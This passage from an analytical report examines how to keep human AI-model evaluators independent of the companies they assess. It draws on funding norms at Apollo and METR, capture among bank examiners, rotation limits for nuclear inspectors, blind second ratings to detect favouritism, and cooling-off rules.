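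Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) explains that Apollo generally charges its clients a fair market rate, at least until a better system exists, because it thinks evaluation should become a proper industry like others. Apollo refuses fees that depend on an evaluation's result, and it takes no other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Employees with a financial interest in a company cannot take part in evaluating it.

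Under the Commission's rules for seconded national experts, the home employer keeps paying the expert, and the Commission limits what she can decide.

| | Commission's seconded experts | METR | Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of pay | Home employer, usually a public body | Donors, and a public contract | The organisation that commissions the work |
| Main protection | No outside instructions, no senior posts, and only the Commission can approve the work | No money from AI companies or donations from leading companies' staff | No fee that depends on the result, and no side grants or investments |
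| Remaining tie | The employer decides the expert's later career | Free use of models, and future access | Future contracts and access |

Apollo's rule against fees that depend on the result protects the current report, but the evaluator still has an incentive to please the company to win the next contract. Gujarat's auditors faced the same incentive. Refusing company money removes it but makes the evaluator depend on donors, who may have strong opinions about AI. It also limits how much work an evaluator can take on, because donations don't rise and fall with the number of models to test.

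A central fund like the one in Gujarat would combine parts of both approaches. AI companies could pay a yearly levy to a public body, which would hire evaluators and decide who assessed whom. A company that disliked a report then could not withhold the fee or choose a more lenient firm next time. It could still cut the evaluator's access unless a law prevented this. Random assignment would also be harder with so few specialist evaluators, and a company might reasonably object to a team that had just spent four months at its closest rival.

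A government unit would have to pay a secondee's whole salary to give her the same protection. For the engineer on £250,000 in the earlier example, replacing the company's subsidy would cost the department another £150,000 a year. She might feel less obliged to the company, but she would still be going back to it.

The Commission's approach has smaller drawbacks. A unit could let a company engineer explain how models work and help build tests, but not set a pass mark or sign a finding. However, the Commission also keeps out most people from private companies, and an AI unit that copied that rule would lose many of the specialists it most wanted to borrow.

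### Recusal and the chain of command

Recusal keeps an expert away from the decisions in which her interests are strongest. It is easy to explain and check, at least when the conflict concerns a single company. No study like the Gujarat trial seems to have tested whether it makes the remaining decisions fairer. A recused engineer can still influence colleagues over lunch, or design a test that her company's model will pass.

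Recusal also deprives the unit of much of the expertise it borrowed the engineer for, since she understands her own company's safeguards better than anyone else there. In a team of ten with four people from the same company, recusal would leave six to test that company's models. Germany accepted this loss in its 2008 rule, which kept outside staff away from work that affected their employer's business interests.

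Even an unbiased expert may have little effect if her superiors can change her findings. In 2009 the New York Fed asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its supervisors had missed so much before the financial crisis. According to Common Dreams' *Inside New York Fed Secret Recordings and Culture Clash* (2014), his report found that examiners were afraid to contradict their superiors, and that managers used consensus and layers of vetting to weaken the examiners' findings. One supervisor described his own experience at the New York Fed as regulatory capture.

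Three years later the New York Fed dismissed Carmen Segarra, an examiner at Goldman Sachs. She claimed she was fired for refusing to withdraw negative findings about the bank. According to American Banker's *New OCC head scraps plan to move big bank examiners off site*, her lawsuit failed, but her recordings of meetings led members of Congress to demand more independent examiners. The first criticism at a U.S. Senate hearing on the subject, *Senate Hearing 113-570*, was that the New York Fed had returned to its old practices despite its reforms.

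The recordings don't establish why the New York Fed dismissed her. But if her account is right, limiting how long examiners stay at a bank would not have helped, because she was a newcomer and the problem was her superiors. Something similar seems to have happened at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), another American bank regulator. American Banker's *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'* reports that in 2024 several FDIC examiners told GAO that managers had overruled their assessments without consulting the team or giving adequate reasons.

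An examiner therefore needs a way to raise disagreements without going through her manager. The OCC lets examiners take them to an ombudsman outside their chain of command, who can investigate. GAO notes that these complaints are not anonymous, because investigators need all the facts. The OCC forbids retaliation, but that might not be enough to reassure a junior examiner.

Good records would also help. GAO found that OCC staff did not have to write down important conversations with bankers, even when these could affect whether the regulator took action. An evaluation unit could keep each assessor's original rating, every later change and the reason for it. Reviewers would need the original rating to tell whether a later change corrected an error or was made as a favour. Keeping these records would take time, and staff might write more guardedly if they expected a parliamentary committee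 to read their notes.

### Did rotation ever work?

The best-known remedy for drift is to move people before they become too comfortable. There is little good evidence on how long an inspector can stay before drifting, even though banks and nuclear power stations have had resident inspectors for decades.

After the Beim report and Segarra's recordings, American bank regulators considered moving their examiners out of the banks. The OCC planned to leave a small number inside and form the rest into regional teams that would compare several banks. Its new head dropped the plan in late 2017, citing Manhattan rents and the burden of travelling between offices. By then the number of examiners based in banks had risen from 430 in 2015 to 517. American Banker reports that the New York Fed had a similar plan for about 200 examiners but had moved only a few.

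The OCC kept rotation instead. The examiner in charge of a large bank has to move to a different bank every five years. Team leads must change position every ten years, but a new role at the same bank counts as a change. Officials told GAO that someone could lead the credit risk team for ten years and then the asset management team for another ten, which would mean 20 years at one bank. The deputy heads who each oversee several banks don't have to rotate. The FDIC had no rotation rule for the case managers who supervise its large banks, and in 2026 GAO was still pressing it to adopt one.

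GAO argues for rotation because long relationships can threaten independence. That is plausible, but none of these reports compares the findings of examiners who rotated with those of examiners who stayed. The closest evidence concerns whole agencies. State and federal supervisors take turns examining some American banks on a fixed timetable, and the federal supervisors lower the banks' ratings about twice as often. This shows that a second supervisor can reach a different conclusion about the same bank, but not that individual examiners become more lenient the longer they stay.

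The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has based inspectors at power stations since 1978. It has limited how long they may stay, and has repeatedly raised the limit.

| When | Longest stay at one site | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| By 1980 | 3 years | Congress feared inspectors would lose objectivity |
| 1981 | 5 years | High turnover and the cost of moving house |
| From 1998 | 7 years, at first as a trial | Expected saving of $1.75 million |
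| 2025 | 10 years | Difficulty in filling posts |

*Discussion of Resident Inspector Demographics and the Balance Between Expertise and Objectivity* (Callan, 1997) is the fullest official account of the five-year limit's effects. Callan, who then ran the NRC's operations, wrote that the limit "appears to have contributed" to objectivity, but offered no measurement of this. He also reported that the share of resident inspectors leaving the programme each year rose from 11% in 1994 to 22% in 1997. Recent vacancies had attracted almost no applicants from inside the agency, so the NRC often hired outsiders, many of whom had worked at nuclear power stations. Moving inspectors to keep them at a distance from industry may therefore lead an agency to recruit their replacements from that industry.

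The five-year limit was probably not the main cause of this turnover. If every inspector had served the full five years, with arrivals spread evenly, the average inspector would have been at the site for two and a half years at any given moment. In November 1997 the averages were 2.1 years for senior inspectors and 1.4 for the others, so many must have left well before they had to, sometimes for a promotion. But compulsory moves made the job less attractive. In 1983 the NRC estimated that relocation cost an inspector about $7,700 on average, and GAO recommended finding an alternative to moving everyone on a fixed schedule.

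The loss of expertise is easier to estimate than the gain in independence. If an inspector needs a year to learn a site properly, she spends a third of her time there learning it under a three-year limit, a fifth under a five-year limit and a tenth under a ten-year limit. The NRC recognised this problem and set a minimum stay of three years in most cases.

The ten-year limit could have been used to test whether long stays matter. However, in the decision that Safford (2025) relayed in *Staff Requirements*, the commissioners asked for an assessment of recruitment and retention instead. The NRC does track a measure called "Resident Inspector Objectivity through Diverse Experience", which it rated red for 2025, and it attributed that rating to the government shutdown. If a lapse in funding can turn the measure red, it presumably reflects what inspectors have been able to do rather than how fairly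 they judge. The NRC (2026) has since extended the ten-year limit to inspectors at nuclear fuel facilities and added guidance on objectivity.

Inspection records might provide a better test. If inspectors drift, they should report fewer or milder problems in their later years at a site, and the number of reported problems should jump when a replacement arrives. But the earlier decline could also mean that the plant became safer, and the jump could mean that the replacement is reporting trivial things her predecessor had rightly learned to ignore. Researchers could check this by asking specialists who didn't know the inspectors to judge how serious the new findings were.

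Time limits of several years would hardly affect embedded evaluators in AI companies, whose first placements mostly last weeks or months. In placements that short, the evaluator's inexperience is probably a bigger problem than his friendships at the company. A short limit for the engineer lent to a government unit would reduce what her company could learn, but it might also return her to the company before she became attached to the unit.

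### How a second rater can detect favouritism

A host could also measure an expert's bias directly instead of trying to prevent every cause of it. Suppose the engineer uses the 1-to-5 severity scale to score 50 findings on her own company's model and 50 on other companies' models. A colleague scores the same 100 findings without seeing her scores or knowing which company made each model. The unit then subtracts the colleague's score from the engineer's for each finding.

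As in the earlier comparison of former employees' ratings, favouritism would appear if her ratings fell further below the colleague's on her own company's model than on other companies' models. For example, she might rate other companies' models 0.1 points lower than the colleague does and her own company's model 0.7 points lower, a difference of 0.6 points.

Whether the 0.6-point gap could be chance depends on how much two honest raters normally disagree. If the differences between their scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, the standard error of the gap between the two sets is √(1/50 + 1/50) = 0.2. The gap is three times that, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the unit would have an 80% chance of detecting true favouritism of about 0.56 points (2.8 × 0.2).

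| Findings in each set | Standard error of the gap | Favouritism detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.28 points | 0.79 points |
| 50 | 0.20 points | 0.56 points |
| 100 | 0.14 points | 0.40 points |
| 392 | 0.07 points | 0.20 points |

An effect as large as the biggest in the forensic experiment, which would be about 0.7 points on this scale, should therefore be detectable with 50 findings in each set but could easily be missed with 25. Small favours would be almost impossible to detect during one secondment. These figures also assume that the findings are independent. Fifty findings from one model that share the same underlying weakness contain less information than 50 unrelated ones.

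At two hours per finding, the second rater would need 200 hours, or about five working weeks. The unit would also need a policy for false alarms. If it checked 20 fair secondees, it would expect to flag one by chance, so a suspicious result should lead to a third opinion rather than an accusation.

The method can fail if an experienced rater recognises a company's model from the way it writes. It also can't detect sympathy with the AI industry in general, because an engineer who was lenient with every company would give low scores in both sets. And a unit that recuses the engineer from her own company's model won't have the scores it needs to test her, unless it lets her score those findings and leaves her scores out of the official result.

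Unlike a manager's review, a blind second rating requires the second rater to commit to a score before any discussion. The second rater therefore can't weaken the first rating, and the second score remains on record if somebody else does. At the OCC, at least two members of an examination team review written conclusions before the bank receives them. They can catch mistakes and unsupported claims, but they already know what the examiner concluded. The New York Fed also had plenty of this kind of review, and Beim thought it had weakened the findings.

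Secrecy makes second ratings harder to arrange. Under METR's confidentiality rules of February 2026, only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model may see its outputs. Others hear of it only by a codename such as "playful-panda". METR would have to admit a second rater to the group with access, which would increase the risk of a leak. But the codenames could help, since a rater given only the codename would at least not be told whose model it was.

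The right to publish protects a finding from a company that would prefer to hide it. It does less when the evaluator has already decided to write something milder. Gujarat's auditors, for example, sent false reports straight to the regulator. But companies also give less access to people who may publish what they see, as the redaction terms that AI companies negotiated in 2026 show. As a compromise, METR lets its staff say that one company's model did better than another's on particular tests, but says they should avoid sweeping judgements about a company outside official publications.

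### After the placement

Cooling-off rules are meant to stop former officials from exploiting their connections. GAO explains that under American law, former federal employees may not represent anyone before the government on a specific case they took part in. Senior officials also may not approach their old agency on anyone's behalf for a year after leaving. These rules restrict contact but not employment, so a senior evaluator could join an AI company the week after she left and help it prepare for her old unit's tests, as long as she kept the unit's secrets and did not lobby her former colleagues.

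A stricter rule would temporarily bar her from working for any AI company. In the earlier example, a lenient report was worth £12,000 to an evaluator and a reputation for strictness was worth £36,000. If a one-year bar took away one of her three years at the higher salary, those values would fall to £8,000 and £24,000. The bar would weaken both incentives by a third, including the useful incentive to build a reputation for strictness. The credit analysts Kempf studied did more accurate work when they had a better chance of moving to a bank, so a bar could make evaluators' work less accurate.

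A narrower bar, covering only the company whose model the evaluator had tested, would do better because leniency towards that company would earn her nothing. Four of the five companies that might value her strictness could still hire her, so strictness would still be worth £28,800 to her. But a unit whose staff all test every leading company couldn't use this rule without closing the whole industry to them. It would have to assign each evaluator to one or two companies, which would leave fewer people able to compare all the companies.

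Any such bar might discourage good people from applying, especially engineers who think of government work as a "tour of duty". The revolving-door studies can't show how many, because they followed only people who had taken the job. A unit could find out by advertising similar posts with cooling-off periods of different lengths and comparing who applied. Until someone does this, a long bar is risky for a unit that already pays far less than its competitors.

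A secondee can't have an ordinary cooling-off period, because returning to her employer is part of the agreement. The company could instead promise to keep her away from its dealings with the unit for a year, and from preparing models for the tests she had seen. The unit would have no easy way to check whether the company kept that promise. Replacing those tests would be safer, but it would take staff time and make new results harder to compare with old ones.

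The unit can also review a secondee's work after she leaves. The FDIC has a process for reviewing the working papers of departing examiners, and GAO recommended changes to help it recognise when a review is necessary. An evaluation unit could do the same for any secondee who had worked on her own company's model, by having someone new rate a sample of her transcripts and comparing those ratings with hers. Knowing about the review from the start might influence her while she was still there. The review would come too late to prevent the publication of an overly mild report, but the unit could still correct the report.
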